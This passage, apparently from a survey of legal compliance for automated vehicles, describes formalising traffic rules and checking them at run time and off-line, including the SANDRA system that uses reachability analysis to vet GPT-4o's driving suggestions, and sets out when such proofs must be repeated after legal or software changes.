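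In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) focus on making the rules readable. They write the junction rules of the Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. A lawyer could read, for instance, that a vehicle can enter a junction if it has a green light and does not have to give way to another vehicle. Simulated cars query these rules as they drive, while separate monitoring programs log possible violations. Another component determines whether each violation is punishable or falls under an exception. The system thus distinguishes excused violations from lawful driving, which Governatori's privacy example showed to be important. The simulated cars always have correct sensor readings.

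Off-line checking is still useful for a car with an adviser. Collenette and colleagues propose using AJPF to prove that the car's decision-making program never ignores a "must":

always ( the adviser returns "must do x" → the car does x )

This property is much simpler than the Highway Code, and the law's complexity stays in the adviser. The car then obeys the law if the adviser represents it correctly and the car describes its situation correctly.

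### Checking a language model's driving decisions

Run-time checking can also be combined with Prakken's training approach. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to suggest what the car should do and reachability analysis to reject unsafe suggestions. A program describes the traffic in words to the language model, which ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". Another program turns each action into a temporal formula, adds the traffic rules, and computes the reachable set. The car takes the highest-ranked action whose reachable set does not become empty. If all three fail, it carries out a fallback.

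In one scene, a car was approaching a junction with traffic lights at about 28 km/h, and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, first suggested accelerating into the right lane, then moving there at constant speed. Both would have led to a collision with the vehicle ahead. The third suggestion, slowing down in the same lane, was safe but failed once the program added the traffic rules. The car was already too close and too fast to keep the legal distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. The fallback then stopped the car.

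Lin and colleagues treat abrupt braking as justified whenever the car is carrying out a fallback. This resolves the conflict, but it also makes the software's own decision to make an emergency stop count as a legal reason for braking. If the software stopped the car because of a false detection, a court might not accept that reason.

They also ran simulations of motorway driving and compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system that uses a language model without formal verification. The results for dense traffic on four lanes, from 30 runs of 30 steps each, were:

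| System | Runs without a collision | Average steps with no collision or breach | Steps spent in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 | – |
| SANDRA, likely behaviour of others | 73% | 10.9 | 7% |
| SANDRA, likely behaviour and traffic rules | 97% | 19.9 | 25% |
| SANDRA, all modelled behaviour of others | 100% | 14.1 | 7% |
| SANDRA, all modelled behaviour and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 27% |

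Considering only the most likely behaviour of other drivers did not prevent every crash, even with frequent fallbacks, because the car could already be in a situation with no safe way out. Even the last version broke at least one of the three rules in about 30% of the steps. Lin and colleagues explain that most scenarios began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it first had to brake. Braking also reduced the distance it covered, from 89 metres without the traffic rules to 70 metres with them.

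The check took 33 milliseconds on average, but GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 80 metres. A much smaller language model running on a local computer took 0.7 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions without a language model was faster than waiting for either model to answer. A language model therefore saves no time, and the only reason to use one would be that it chooses better among the safe actions.

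In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions was safe 99.8% of the time on average. This test did not include the traffic rules, and the program was given the other vehicles' actual movements, which a car on the road would have to predict. Stronger language models would probably make better suggestions, but safety would still depend on the predictions and the fallback.

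SANDRA also treats a non-empty reachable set as proof that an action is safe, although its sets, like Lercher and Althoff's, are slightly too large. It would be safer to execute an action only after the planner has found an actual path within the set and verified it.

### When to repeat the off-line check

A car that uses run-time checks may still depend on off-line proofs, and these can go out of date. An old proof survives a change if the model still includes everything the car and its surroundings can do, and if the new rule permits everything that the old one did. This gives different answers for different changes:

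| Change | What happens to the old proof |
|---|---|
| The legislature adds an exception to a prohibition | It still holds |
| The legislature removes an exception | Repeat the check for every rule that used the exception |
| A court requires a longer safe distance | Repeat the check with the new threshold |
| The speed limit goes up | The car still obeys the limit, but it may now drive slowly enough to impede traffic |
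| Developers change the planner or retrain a network | Repeat the check on the new version |
| Developers change the perception software | A proof about decisions holds if the model allowed every possible report, but the error rates need measuring again |
| The car moves to a city with trams | Add trams and the rules about them, then repeat the check |

To know which proofs a legal change affects, a manufacturer has to know where its software uses each rule. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, say that many rules are only implicit in various parts of the software, and argue that developers should state them explicitly in one place. The manufacturer also has to learn about the change in time, which is a particular problem in the United States, where states and local authorities make many of the rules. A 2021 draft plan for the US Federal Highway Administration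 examines how to set up a shared database of traffic laws for automated vehicles, to which state and local authorities could contribute.

A separate adviser can reduce the work. The proof that a car never ignores a "must" does not depend on which rules the adviser contains, so a manufacturer could replace the British rules with Dutch ones and keep the proof. But the Dutch rules might use terms the car's software does not define, such as "funeral procession", require an action the car cannot perform, or require two incompatible actions at once. Engineers would have to rule out these problems before relying on the old proof in the Netherlands.

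Some changes happen without any decision by a legislature or developer. Tyres wear down, and drivers may learn that they can safely cut in front of a cautious robotaxi. A manufacturer can detect such changes by collecting the alarms from assumption monitors across its fleet. If cars on one route repeatedly raise the same alarm, the engineers should widen the model to include what the cars encountered and run the off-line check again.
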